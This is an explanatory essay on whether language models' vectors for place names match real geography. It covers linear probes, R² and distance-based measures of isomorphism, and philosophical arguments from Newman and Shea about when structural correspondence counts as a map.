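# Do language models' internal vectors match the geography of the real world, and can linear probes tell?

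## Background on word vectors, hidden states and linear probes

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict words. It works on numbers, so it turns every word or name it processes into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The vectors for place names carry some information about where the places are. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) investigated how much, such as whether a model's vectors can be used to locate Rome given the positions of Paris and Berlin.

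A linear probe is a formula, separate from the language model, that learns to turn the model's vectors into latitudes and longitudes. Researchers give the probe, but not the model, the coordinates of cities such as Paris and Berlin, then test whether it puts another city, such as Rome, in the right place. With the small models of 2021, the probe missed by thousands of kilometres on average. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) reported much better results with larger models. Some researchers read such results as a sign that the model contains a map, while others think they show only that texts about nearby places resemble each other.

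### From a place name to a vector

The older way of making vectors gives each word one fixed vector. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, describe a widely used method for this, skip-gram. Every word $w$ gets two vectors, $u_w$ and $v_w$. The program moves through the text and, at each word, predicts the words within a few positions of it. The probability it gives to word $w_i$ appearing near word $w_j$ is

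$$p(w_i \mid w_j) = \frac{\exp(u_{w_i}^\top v_{w_j})}{\sum_{l=1}^{V} \exp(u_l^\top v_{w_j})}$$

where $V$ is the number of words in the vocabulary. Training nudges the vectors so that the neighbours that really occur become more probable. Words that appear in similar company, such as *lake* and *river*, therefore end up with similar vectors. Differences between vectors can carry meaning too: subtracting the vector for Paris from the one for France gives about the same result as subtracting Rome from Italy.

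Static word vectors are learned entirely from co-occurrence statistics, which are counts of how often words appear near each other. After training, "Paris" has the same vector in a sentence about France as in one about Paris, Texas.

A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a rare place name may take up several. Each token starts with a fixed vector much like a static word vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer changes a token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens and by further computation on that token alone. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state and, unlike a static vector, it depends on context. After a few layers, "Paris" next to "Texas" can have a different hidden state from "Paris" next to "Seine".

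Researchers must therefore choose which hidden state represents the place. The Llama-2 models that Gurnee and Tegmark studied process text from left to right, so in "Los Angeles" the hidden state at "Los" contains nothing about the word after it. They therefore used the hidden state at the last token of each name. This gives one vector per name per layer, with 4,096 numbers in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest. Liétard and colleagues put each name into short sentences such as "She moved to X", averaged the last four layers, and then averaged over the pieces of the name if it had more than one. "The vector for Rome" can therefore mean different things in different studies, and a difference in results may come from this choice as well as from the models.

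### How a linear probe works

A linear probe is a linear formula that predicts a property, such as a place's location, from a model's vectors. Researchers fit it using labelled examples.

First, run all the place names through the model and save the vectors. Then split the places at random into a training set and a test set; Liétard and colleagues used 80% for training and 20% for testing. Stack the training vectors into a matrix $A$ with one row per place, and put the true latitudes and longitudes into a matrix $Y$ with two columns. Now find the weights $W$ that best turn the first into the second. Gurnee and Tegmark did this by ridge regression:

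$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_{W} \; \|Y - AW\|_2^2 + \lambda \|W\|_2^2 = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

The first term is the total squared error on the training places. The second is a penalty on large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. The penalty matters because the probe has thousands of adjustable weights for each coordinate. Without it, the formula could fit a few thousand training places almost perfectly by exploiting accidents in their vectors, and then fail on new ones. Gurnee and Tegmark chose $\lambda$ by leaving out single training places and checking how well the rest predicted them. (Liétard and colleagues used Lasso, a close relative of ridge regression with a different penalty.)

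The probe predicts a test place's coordinates by multiplying its vector by $\hat{W}$. The predicted latitude and longitude are each a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, with separate weights for each. Fitting and using the probe does not change the language model. If the predictions are good on places the probe was not fitted to, location is linearly decodable from the vectors.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the usual reason for insisting on such a simple formula. When a very complex formula reads out the property, its success shows mainly that the information was present in the input and that the network did not destroy it. It shows little about what the network has done with the information. A weighted sum limits how much of the computation the probe can do itself, although with thousands of weights it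 can still do some.

The common score is R², the share of variance explained. For latitude, with $y_i$ the true value for place $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ the predicted one and $\bar{y}$ the average of the true values,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect probe scores 1. A probe that does only as well as guessing the average latitude for every place scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

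R² measures a probe's error relative to the spread of the test places, so a score of 0.9 can still leave large errors in kilometres. Suppose the test places are spread around the world, with a standard deviation of 20° in latitude and 60° in longitude, and the probe scores 0.9 on each. One tenth of the variance remains unexplained, so the typical error is $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$ of the standard deviation. This is about 6.3° of latitude, or 700 km, and 19° of longitude, which is about 1,570 km at the latitude of Rome. An eastward error of that size would put Rome in the Black Sea. If the places were all in one small country, with a standard deviation of 2° in both latitude and longitude, the same R² would mean typical errors of 70 km or less in each direction. A probe can therefore have a high R² on a world map while locating places little more precisely than by continent.

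Gurnee and Tegmark point out that an error of 500 km is far more serious on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia, so they also report a "proximity error". For Rome, for example, this is the fraction of places whose predicted positions are closer to Rome's true position than Rome's own predicted position is. Lower is better, and random predictions score 0.5.

### Why anyone expected a match

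We might expect the vectors to reflect geography because people mention places together when something connects them. Liétard and colleagues give the example of Copenhagen and Malmö, which are in different countries but share a bridge that people write about. Thousands of such links might together form a rough map.

The other reason comes from translation. Mikolov and colleagues plotted the vectors for the numbers one to five in English and in Spanish, and after a rotation the two plots looked similar. They found the same for animals. So they fitted a linear map from English vectors to Spanish ones on 5,000 common words and their translations, and tested it on the next 1,000. With the larger of their text collections, the Spanish vector nearest to the mapped English one belonged to the correct translation 53% of the time. Their explanation was that all common languages share concepts "grounded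 in the real world". Researchers call vector spaces that match in this way nearly isomorphic, meaning roughly that they have the same structure up to a simple transformation such as a rotation.

If models of different languages match each other because the languages describe the same world, each model should also match the world. Liétard and colleagues tested this conjecture using geography, where the true arrangement of places is known.

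Word vectors in different languages match less closely than this suggests. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) took the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations, linked each word to its nearest neighbours, and got two graphs with different connections. When they repeated this with ten random samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations, the graphs matched exactly only once. This is a strict test, since a single misplaced link fails it. But they also tried a method that aligns two languages without a dictionary. It found the correct translation for 82% of test words from English to Spanish, but for almost none from English to Finnish.

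Poor alignment between different languages' word vectors was partly due to too little training. Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020), in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, trained English vectors on small samples of text and tried to align them with English vectors from the full Wikipedia. Even though both sets were English, they aligned perfectly only when the samples reached about a million sentences for frequent words and five million for rarer ones. Spanish vectors from a small sample were as hard to align with English as Quechua vectors were. They also noted the rival to the same-world explanation, which is that languages impose their own structure on how people divide up the world. That would make mismatches common. Spanish *dedo*, for instance, covers both fingers and toes.

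The newest evidence comes from the hidden states of transformers that were each trained on a single language, with no shared text. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used sentences and their translations to fit one rotation between each pair of models. On new sentences, the rotated vector was closest to that of the correct translation 89% of the time, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, a 2025 study of English, Chinese and French, also reports that models of different languages converge, and it too attributes this to a shared world.

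Zhou and colleagues then tested whether the rotated vectors work inside the other model. They took an English model's hidden state for a country name, rotated it, and substituted it for the hidden state of a different country's name in a German model that was completing a sentence about a capital. In 85% of cases, the German model gave the inserted country's capital a higher probability than before, compared with about 50% for random vectors. The paper describes this as flipping the prediction, but the measure counts any rise in probability, even if the model's top prediction stays the same.

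These results have limited bearing on maps. Mikolov and colleagues removed names from their texts before testing translation, and Vulić and colleagues left them out of their English–Spanish test words, so neither result is direct evidence about places. Zhou and colleagues found that similarity of syntax was the best single predictor of how well two models matched. The world is the same for every pair of languages, so it can't explain why some pairs match better than others. Even a perfect match between two languages would not show that either one matches real geography, just as two copies of the London Underground diagram match each other exactly without preserving the distances in London.

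### Decoding, arrangement and use

It helps to keep apart several things that people may mean when they say that a model "has a map".

The weakest claim is that the positions can be decoded, meaning that one weighted sum of the numbers in the vector gives latitude and another gives longitude. A linear probe tests this claim.

A stronger claim is that places closer together on the globe have vectors that are closer together. A probe that predicts coordinates accurately does not establish this, because it uses only two directions out of thousands, and the vectors can differ in the others for reasons unrelated to location. For example, if most of the variation among city vectors reflected how famous the cities are, Rome's vector might be closer to New York's than to that of a small town in Lazio, even though a probe could still recover the coordinates of all three.

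The remaining claim is that the model uses the arrangement, for example when it answers which of two cities lies further north. Gurnee and Tegmark state that successful decoding does not imply use. To test for use, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the model's answers change accordingly. The country–capital experiment is a test of this kind, but it replaced whole hidden states, so it can't show whether information about location played a part.

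### Maps and world models

The phrase "world model" causes trouble because researchers use it for both a picture of how things are arranged and a mechanism for working out what would happen. Li and colleagues define the first kind. Let $\alpha$ be the process by which the world produces text, $f_1$ the part of the network that turns text into a hidden state, and $g$ a simple function such as a linear probe. The hidden state contains a world model if

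$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

where $\varphi_1$ is a simple description of the world, here a table of coordinates. In words, reading a place's position off the hidden state gives the same answer as looking it up on a map. They add a condition before they call such a model "learned": no equally simple function of the input data should give the same result. Geography is one of their worries here, because co-occurrence counts may already contain a rough linear map before any network has processed them.

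*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) uses a similar definition, under which a model has a world model if a linear probe can recover a fixed layout from its hidden states. It acknowledges that this is narrower than a model of change or of cause and effect. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) starts from the broader sense, in which a world model describes how the world evolves and how actions change what happens next. Such a model can be used to reason about cases that never occurred, like what would happen if there were no water under a diver. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) defines a world model as a set of possible states plus a rule that assigns each input to one of them, and looks for one by examining how a model adapts to new tasks.

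Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan without having learned a coherent map of the streets. When researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance fell sharply. With a consistent street map and a way to search it, the model could have found detours.

By this standard, a table of coordinates inside a language model is a static map, and it becomes part of a world model only if the language model uses it to make inferences. Gurnee and Tegmark claimed only that the models they studied have "basic ingredients" of a world model. They wrote that representations of space and time are not in themselves a dynamic causal model, and they only conjectured that such a model is built on these representations.

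## What a near-isomorphism between embeddings and a map would require

An embedding is the vector a model has for a word or name. Liétard and colleagues asked how far the embeddings of place names are isomorphic to real geography, and treated a linear probe for coordinates as a test of this. But a probe can succeed even when the vectors and the map have very different structures. Other conditions are closer to what "isomorphic" means, and a set of vectors can meet some of them but not others.

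Isaac (2019) suggests that we should read talk of isomorphism outside mathematics as allegorical. We can be more literal with vectors and maps, because both are sets of numbers, but we have to say which relations should match.

### A match in both directions

In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), the mathematician M. H. A. Newman says that two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that two members of the first are related exactly when their partners in the second are related. His example is a group of people, some of whom know each other. A drawing with a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who are acquainted has the same structure as the group. A line between two strangers would break the match, and so would a missing line between two acquaintances.

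For geography, we pair each place with its vector. If the relation is closeness, two places must have close vectors if and only if they are close on the ground.

A linear probe maps vectors to positions but not positions to vectors, and it can map many different vectors to the same position. The smallest Llama-2 model's vectors have 4,096 numbers each, so a probe for latitude and longitude leaves 4,094 independent directions in which a vector can change by any amount without changing the predicted position.

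The probe can also undo any stretching. Suppose the first number in each vector is 100 times the latitude and the second is the longitude. A weight of 0.01 on the first number recovers the latitude perfectly. But the vectors place a town one degree north further away than a town 90 degrees east.

### Five conditions and how to measure them

Let $x_i$ be the position of place $i$ on a flat map, $w_i$ its vector, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ the length of a vector, so that $\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert$ is the distance between two vectors. The table lists five possible meanings of "the vectors match the map". The first two concern coordinates and the next two concern distances. Each pair starts with the weaker condition, and the fifth condition is the strongest.

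| Condition | Exact form, for all places | How to measure "near" |
|---|---|---|
| Linear decodability | $A w_i + b = x_i$ | R², or error in kilometres |
| Affine image | $w_i = B x_i + c$ | Residual: the variation in the vectors that the map leaves unexplained |
| Same neighbours | The $m$ places nearest to $i$ are the same by vector as on the map: $N_m(w_i) = N_m(x_i)$ | Share of neighbours in common |
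| Same order of distances | $\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert < \lVert x_k - x_l \rVert$ exactly when $\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert < \lVert w_k - w_l \rVert$ | Rank correlation of distances |
| Similarity | $\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert = s \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$ with one scale $s$ | Stress, or the residual after the best rotation |

If the vectors are an affine image of the map, they are themselves a flat map, lying on a plane inside the high-dimensional space. The matrix $B$ may stretch or slant this map, but straight roads stay straight and the midpoint between two towns stays the midpoint. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, define a "linear world model" in this way. Their paper is about vision models, but the definition carries over. It allows for a residual $\varepsilon$:

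$$w_i = W\tilde{z}_i + \mu + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon \rVert^2 \le \sigma^2 \lVert W \rVert_F^2$$

Here $\tilde{z}_i$ contains the true coordinates, transformed so that they are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. The residual is the part of the vector that is uncorrelated with the coordinates, and $\sigma^2$ limits its size relative to the part that the coordinates explain. Reverse prediction, which predicts the vectors from the coordinates, measures this relative size.

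An exact affine image guarantees decodability as long as $B$ does not flatten the map onto a line or a point. We can then recover the positions with $A = (B^\top B)^{-1} B^\top$. Kutluozen and colleagues call their condition strictly stronger than decodability, but their formula does not rule out flattening. Suppose each vector has two numbers. The first is ten times the rescaled latitude, and the second is random noise with a variance of 1. The map explains 100/101 of the variation, or 99%, so the vectors meet the definition with $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, but nobody could recover longitude from them. We therefore need to check each coordinate even when the overall score is good.

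A similarity preserves all distances up to one common scale. The vectors may be a rotated, reflected, shifted or enlarged copy of the map, but nothing else. This guarantees all four of the other conditions. The usual measure of how far a set of vectors falls short is stress:

$$\text{stress} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j} \left( \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert - s \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert \right)^2}{\sum_{i<j} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2}}$$

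with $s$ chosen to make it as small as possible. A perfect similarity has a stress of 0.

Procrustes analysis is another way to measure this. It rotates one set of points onto the other as well as it can and then looks at what remains. Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023), in *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements*, used it to compare language models' vectors for words with brain scans of people taking in the same words. With one set of points in the columns of $X$ and the other in $Z$, they looked for

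$$\min_R \lVert RX - Z \rVert_F \quad \text{subject to} \quad R^\top R = I$$

The condition on $R$ allows rotations and reflections but no stretching. Both sets need the same number of dimensions, so where they differed, the researchers reduced the larger set to the directions in which it varied most. Doing this for a map would keep only two or three directions out of thousands. If those mostly reflected how famous the places are, the comparison would miss any map in the other directions.

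A looser requirement is that the distances between items have the same order in both spaces. Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues also measured this, using representational similarity analysis. They listed the distances between all pairs of items in each space and computed the rank correlation between the two lists. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same, around 0 if the lists are unrelated and −1 if the order is reversed.

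If distances between places have the same order in the embeddings as on the map, each place has the same nearest neighbours in both, but a linear probe may still be unable to recover the positions exactly. For example, suppose four towns on a straight road at kilometres 0, 1, 3 and 7 have the one-number vectors 0, 1, 3.5 and 10. The six distances between the towns come in the same order in both lists. No formula of the form $aw + b$, where $w$ is a town's vector, recovers all four positions exactly, though the best one has an R² of 0.99.

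An affine image also doesn't guarantee the same neighbours, since it can stretch one axis 100 times as much as the other. Vectors can keep every place's neighbours while getting the long distances wrong. If the vectors for the towns along a straight coast lie on a horseshoe, each town can still have the right neighbours, but the two ends of the coast are much too close together. So good results on coordinates don't guarantee good results on distances, or the reverse.

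### Four places that a probe decodes perfectly

A small example shows how badly the two can come apart. Put four towns at the corners of a square, at $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, and give the town at $(x, y)$ the vector $(x, y, 10xy)$:

| Town | Position | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| North-east | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 10) |
| South-east | (1, −1) | (1, −1, −10) |
| South-west | (−1, −1) | (−1, −1, 10) |
| North-west | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1, −10) |

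A linear probe only has to read off the first two numbers. It gets every position exactly right, with an R² of 1.

On the map, neighbouring corners are 2 apart and opposite corners are about 2.8 apart. The vectors for the north-east and south-east towns differ by $(0, 2, 20)$, so they are $\sqrt{404} \approx 20.1$ apart. The vectors for the north-east and south-west towns differ by only $(2, 2, 0)$, so they are about 2.8 apart. Each town's nearest neighbour among the vectors is the town furthest from it on the map, and the rank correlation between map distances and vector distances is −1, the lowest possible value.

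The third number could be anything that affects the model's vectors more than location does. If people in the north-east and south-west towns speak one language and people in the other two speak another, a model of text might well place the two pairs of towns far apart. The towns' positions account for only 2 of the 102 units of variance in these vectors.

Testing the probe on new places would not reveal the problem. If every place in the square had a vector of the form $(x, y, 10xy)$, the same probe would locate all of them perfectly. A perfect score with a linear probe, even on held-out places, therefore can't establish an isomorphism of distances.

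A linear probe's failure is more informative than its success, because a similarity between the vectors and the map would guarantee that the probe could decode locations. Liétard and colleagues found errors of thousands of kilometres and suggested that the vectors were presumably not isomorphic to geography. Such errors do count against an isomorphism, but using latitude and longitude as the target complicates the inference, as explained below.

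### Fitting any labels at all

If three pencils stand upright on a table with their bases in a triangle, a flat sheet of card can rest on all three tips, whatever the pencils' lengths. With a fourth pencil, the card usually can't touch every tip.

A linear probe does the same with more dimensions. For each coordinate, it has $d + 1$ adjustable values: one weight for each of the $d$ numbers in the vector, plus a constant. Fitting $n$ places exactly means solving $n$ equations. An exact solution always exists if $n$ is no larger than $d + 1$ and the vectors are in general position (roughly, no vector lies in the flat space through some of the others). This holds for any labels, so a probe could exactly fit the countries' telephone codes, or their latitudes after someone had shuffled them.

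Overfitting is a real risk with countries, because there are so few of them. Liétard and colleagues had 249 countries and territories and fitted each probe on about 199 of them, using vectors of 300 to 1,024 numbers. Without a penalty on the weights, a probe could have matched the training countries to any set of coordinates. With the 3,527 cities, a probe could not have fitted arbitrary coordinates perfectly, but its hundreds of weights could still have fitted many chance patterns.

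Testing a probe on places left out of its training data solves this problem. If Rome is left out, a probe fitted to shuffled coordinates would put it in Italy only by chance. If a probe fitted to the real coordinates of other places puts Rome roughly where it belongs, the vectors must vary with location in some regular way.

However, the network may not have learned this regularity. Kutluozen and colleagues showed this with a simulation. They took points in a square, turned each point's coordinates into 256 random waves, and fed these into a small, untrained network with random weights. A linear probe on the network's output recovered the coordinates of test points almost perfectly once the network had about 100 units. This works because, given enough random functions of a position, some weighted sum of them comes close to the position itself.

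They then plotted the recovered coordinates against the largest direction the probe ignored. In the untrained network, the points lay on a saddle like $(x, y, 10xy)$. In a network trained with a strong penalty on large weights, they lay on a flat plane. The probe scored almost perfectly on both networks.

A language model, by contrast, takes a name as input. The name "Rome" contains no coordinates for random weights to work on, though a shared ending like *-burg* may give a hint. So when a probe on a language model accurately locates places it wasn't trained on, most of the information must have come from the model's training text. But the simulation still applies to the next step, which is inferring from the presence of that information that the vectors are arranged like a map.

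### A flat target or a round one

The conditions above compare the vectors with a flat map, but the Earth is round. Latitude and longitude are convenient labels, but differences in them are poor measures of distance. A degree of longitude is about 111 km at the equator and half that at 60° north. Longitude also jumps from 180 to −180 in the Pacific. Suva in Fiji and Apia in Samoa are about 10° of longitude apart, but their longitudes are 178 and −172, a difference of 350. If a model sensibly placed the vectors for the two cities close together, a probe for longitude would still have to give them values at opposite ends of the map.

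No flat map of the Earth can keep all distances correct. For example, the points on the equator at 0° and 180° are 20,000 km apart along the surface. The point on the equator at 90° east is 10,000 km from each of them, so a flat map with correct distances would have to place it exactly halfway between them. The North Pole is also 10,000 km from each of them, so the map would have to place it at the same spot, even though the Pole and the point at 90° east are 10,000 km apart.

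The argument works in any number of dimensions, so straight-line distances between vectors cannot match all distances along the Earth's surface, even if each vector has thousands of numbers. They can match straight-line distances through the Earth, since a globe fits into three dimensions. For places 1,000 km apart, the surface and straight-line distances differ by only about a kilometre. For opposite points on the globe, the surface distance is about 20,000 km and the straight-line distance about 12,700 km. Both measures rank distances in the same order, so a comparison that uses only that order, or only neighbours, gives the same result with either.

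The choice of coordinates matters a lot for a linear probe. Suppose a model's vectors formed a perfect globe, with each place at $(\cos\varphi\cos\lambda,\ \cos\varphi\sin\lambda,\ \sin\varphi)$ for latitude $\varphi$ and longitude $\lambda$. For places spread evenly over the Earth, the best linear formula would predict latitude with an R² of 0.99 but longitude with an R² of only 9/16, or about 0.56. A probe can therefore score low on longitude even when the vectors match the geography perfectly. If the vectors instead formed a perfect flat chart of latitude and longitude, a linear probe for the first of the three globe coordinates would score 0. Real cities cluster on land, so their exact figures would differ. The test for an affine image has the same weakness, and Kutluozen and colleagues note that it gives a low score to anything a model encodes faithfully along a curve.

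In the LessWrong post *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's probe for latitude and longitude on a newer model, Llama-3-8B, and then fitted a probe for three-dimensional coordinates. On landmarks kept for testing, the second probe missed by an average of 535 miles (about 860 km) measured through the Earth, roughly the distance from Paris to Berlin. He had first removed some 7,000 of the 40,000 landmarks because the model could not name the right country for them, which probably improved the score.

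The post concludes that the model contains good linear representations of both an atlas and a globe. Neither is a linear function of the other, so if both probes work well, the vectors must contain more than either one. They seem to hold enough different functions of location to build both. The post also raises the question of whether models use the globe, which fitting a probe can't answer.

### Why structure alone is cheap

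Someone who believes in the map could object that the distance between whole vectors need not be the relation that counts in the four-corner example. If we measure distance only in the directions that the probe picks out, as $\lVert A(w_i - w_j) \rVert$, the four vectors form a perfect square and the third number has no effect.

If we may choose the relation after looking at the map, we can find a match almost anywhere. Newman raised essentially this objection in 1928 against Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* that we can know only the structure of the world beyond our perceptions. On his view, we can know that the world's parts stand in some relation with a certain pattern, but not what the relation is.

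Newman replied that this tells us almost nothing, because any collection with the right number of members has some relation with any given pattern. Suppose we write the name of a different country on each of 200 pebbles and call two pebbles "linked" if their countries share a border. The links then have exactly the same structure as the borders between those countries, but all we have learned about the pebbles is that there are 200 of them.

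Newman considered a way out, which is to allow only "real" relations and exclude any that are just lists of pairs. He thought this restriction was too easy to get around. Once the objects have names, "has a name from a different alphabet" is a real relation, and we can produce the pattern we want by choosing which objects to name with Greek letters and which with Roman ones. He also considered allowing only "important" relations, but Russell's theory describes only the pattern of relations in the unperceived world, which isn't enough to tell which ones are important. Newman concluded that a statement about structure is informative only when we specify the relation it concerns. Votsis, in *Is Structure Not Enough*, writes that Newman's paper went almost unnoticed until Demopoulos and Friedman revived it in 1985.

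Researchers who study language models are in a better position than Russell because they can inspect the vectors and name the relation in advance. Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues answer Newman this way. They compared nearest neighbours among the model's vectors with nearest neighbours among the brain scans, rather than looking for any relation that would make the model match the brain, and the neighbours could easily have failed to match. The equivalent for geography is to decide beforehand to compare distances between whole vectors with distances on the ground.

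A linear probe falls somewhere in between. Its two directions come from fitting, so the relation is partly constructed to match the map. But if the probe also works on places left out of the fitting, the match is more than the trivial one Newman described. The pebbles would fail this test, because nothing about a new pebble shows which others it should be linked to until someone looks up its country. A good score on left-out places still doesn't show whether the model itself uses those two directions or only the researchers do.

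### Relations that the system itself uses

Philosophers of mental representation have mostly answered the problem by asking what the system does with the structure. Nicholas Shea's *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) argues that an isomorphism can help explain what something represents only if the system uses it, and therefore is able to use it.

Shea (2018), in the chapter *Structural Correspondence*, points out that the pebbles scattered on Horse Guards Parade in London already matched the settlements, mountains and rivers of India under some mapping or other. The British still went to enormous trouble to carry out the Survey of India. The survey produced maps on which distance on the page, a relation that readers can easily see, matched distance on the ground, a relation that the British cared about.

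Shea defines a structural correspondence between a system's internal states and the world as exploitable by the system if its processing is systematically sensitive to the relation among those states and the corresponding relation in the world matters to what the system does. The correspondence fixes what the states represent only if it also helps explain how the system succeeds at its tasks.

Shea's main example is place cells, cells in a rat's hippocampus that fire only when the rat is in a particular spot. A scientist can work out where the rat is from which cells are firing, much as a probe can be used to predict where a city is from its vector. Shea points out that this alone does not show that the rat has a map, because it involves no relation between the cells. The cells are not even arranged in the brain in the order of the places.

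The better evidence is that cells for nearby places tend to activate one another. When the rat rests, the cells fire in sequences that correspond to routes, including routes it is about to take. If the rat chooses the route with the shortest sequence, as Shea supposes, it is using the links between cells as a stand-in for distances between places. The colour of the cells or their position in the tissue might also match the layout of the room, but nothing in the rat's brain responds to that.

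Honeybees are a contrasting case. A bee dances to show other bees where to find nectar, and the differences between dances match the differences between locations. According to Shea, though, a bee that follows a dance doesn't compare it with others, so the bees don't use the relations between dances. Similarly, a language model could use the vector for Rome to answer which continent Rome is in, even if nothing in the model depends on the distance between that vector and the one for Paris.

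Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, say that the match between a representation and what it represents need only be as close as the task requires. A model could name the right continent with a very rough map, but it would need a much more accurate one to say which of two Italian towns is further north. On this view, no single value of stress or rank correlation determines whether vectors count as a map.

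Lee and Calder list three requirements besides the match itself. The structure must guide what the system does, and the system must be able to use the structure when the thing it stands for is absent and to detect errors in it. They regard the match and these requirements together as sufficient for representation but not necessary, since there may be other ways to represent things. So a model whose vectors fail the test may still represent where places are without using a map.

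*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies this approach to language models and splits it into two questions. The first is whether the model's processing depends on the relations among its vectors, which researchers can test by changing the vectors. The second is whether the model succeeds because those relations match the world.

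The second is harder because a model of text could match the world incidentally. Suppose the distances between city vectors match how people write about cities, and how people write about cities matches geography. Then the vectors will match geography too, even if only their match with the writing explains why the model predicts text well. Williams takes seriously the possibility that text-only models represent the real world, but he thinks a structural match alone can't show it.

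To illustrate the difference, he imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is now wrong about Poland but right about what people are likely to write. The first stage of a language model's training rewards only predicting what people write. This usually matches the facts, so the two kinds of accuracy are hard to tell apart. To separate them, researchers would need places where what people usually write differs from the actual geography.

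## Why a whole map is harder to match than neighbour relations

Researchers often test what a language model has learned about places one pair at a time, for example whether Italy borders Austria. Sharing a border is a local relation, because we can check it without knowing where any other country is. Position on a map is a global relation, because it depends on how all the places are arranged. Liétard and colleagues argued that tests of local relations are too easy and that researchers should also test global relations, which are "not easily saturated".

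### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when every model scores near the top, so the scores no longer separate good representations from poor ones. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 tests of language models and found that nearly half were saturated. They define a test as saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score that seems achievable. If the scores bunch together lower down, they call the test stagnated.

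*SimGuide* (2026) has an example from outside geography. It compares several ways of describing a user to a model that plans tasks. With Llama 3.3 70B, all five comparisons between methods showed a clear difference. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5, only two did, because most tasks already had perfect scores under most methods and a better description could not raise them.

The same could happen with geography. If every model scored 98% on judging whether two cities are in the same country, the test could not distinguish a model with an accurate map from one that had only learned which cities belong to which country.

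### Shuffling the countries

Suppose a model's city vectors lie on a plane, with a tight cluster for each country and the clusters arranged as on a real map. Now suppose the clusters trade places, while the layout within each one stays the same. The Italian cities go where the Japanese ones were, the Japanese cities go where the Chilean ones were, and so on.

Each country's cities are still close together in their own separate cluster, so a test that counts two cities as being in the same country when their vectors are close gives the same score as before. With 200 countries there are about $10^{375}$ ways to arrange the clusters, and they all get the same score on this test. But the coordinates are now badly wrong. Rome is where Tokyo should be, almost 10,000 km away.

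A probe can predict coordinates well even if the vectors' country clusters are not arranged like a map. If the vectors have more dimensions than there are countries, the clusters need not lie on a plane, and a newly fitted probe can learn a separate position for each one, whatever their arrangement. It would then place a new Italian city in Italy. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) therefore compares probes with an "oracle" that is given only each place's country and predicts the average position of that country's training places. Leaving whole countries out when fitting the probe also guards against this problem.

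Shared borders are harder to preserve than same-country relations, since swapping Italy with Japan would give both the wrong neighbours. But a map that preserves every border can still be wrong. Apart from overseas territories such as French Guiana, no land border links a country in the Americas to one elsewhere, so we could turn the Americas upside down or move them into the Indian Ocean without changing any borders. Iceland, Madagascar and New Zealand have no land borders, so they could go anywhere in the open sea.

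### Counting the constraints

The 3,527 cities in Liétard and colleagues' data form $3527 \times 3526 / 2 = 6{,}218{,}101$ pairs, each with its own distance. A flat map of the cities needs two numbers per city. Three of these numbers make no difference to the distances, because we can slide the whole map in two directions and rotate it. This leaves

$$2 \times 3527 - 3 = 7051$$

free numbers, which determine all 6.2 million distances. (The count is the same on a globe, because there are also three independent ways to turn a globe.)

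The distances therefore have to agree with one another. Suppose towns A and C are $\sqrt{2}$ km apart, and towns B and D are each 1 km from both A and C. On a flat map, B and D must then also be $\sqrt{2}$ km apart, so that the four towns form a square, unless B and D are in the same spot.

Answers about separate pairs don't have to agree in this way. A probe could classify Rome and Milan as in the same country, and Milan and Turin too, but not Rome and Turin. These three answers can't all be true, yet only one of them would count as wrong.

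A coordinate probe assigns each city a point, so its predictions can't be inconsistent in this way. They always form a map, though it may be the wrong one.

### The three tasks of Liétard and colleagues

In 2021, Liétard and colleagues compared local and global tests on the same models. They used Word2Vec, a set of static word vectors trained on news articles, and three kinds of transformer. BERT and RoBERTa, each in a base and a large version, learn to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. GPT-2 learns to predict the next word. They tested the models on 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 people and 249 countries and territories, each located at its geographical centre.

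The first task was to predict coordinates. The researchers used a linear probe and, for comparison, a small neural network with one layer of 100 units. They measured the average error in kilometres. The second task was to predict population with the same two kinds of probe, scored by mean squared error. The third was to predict whether two countries share a border from their vectors. For this they used only the neural network and measured the percentage of correct answers.

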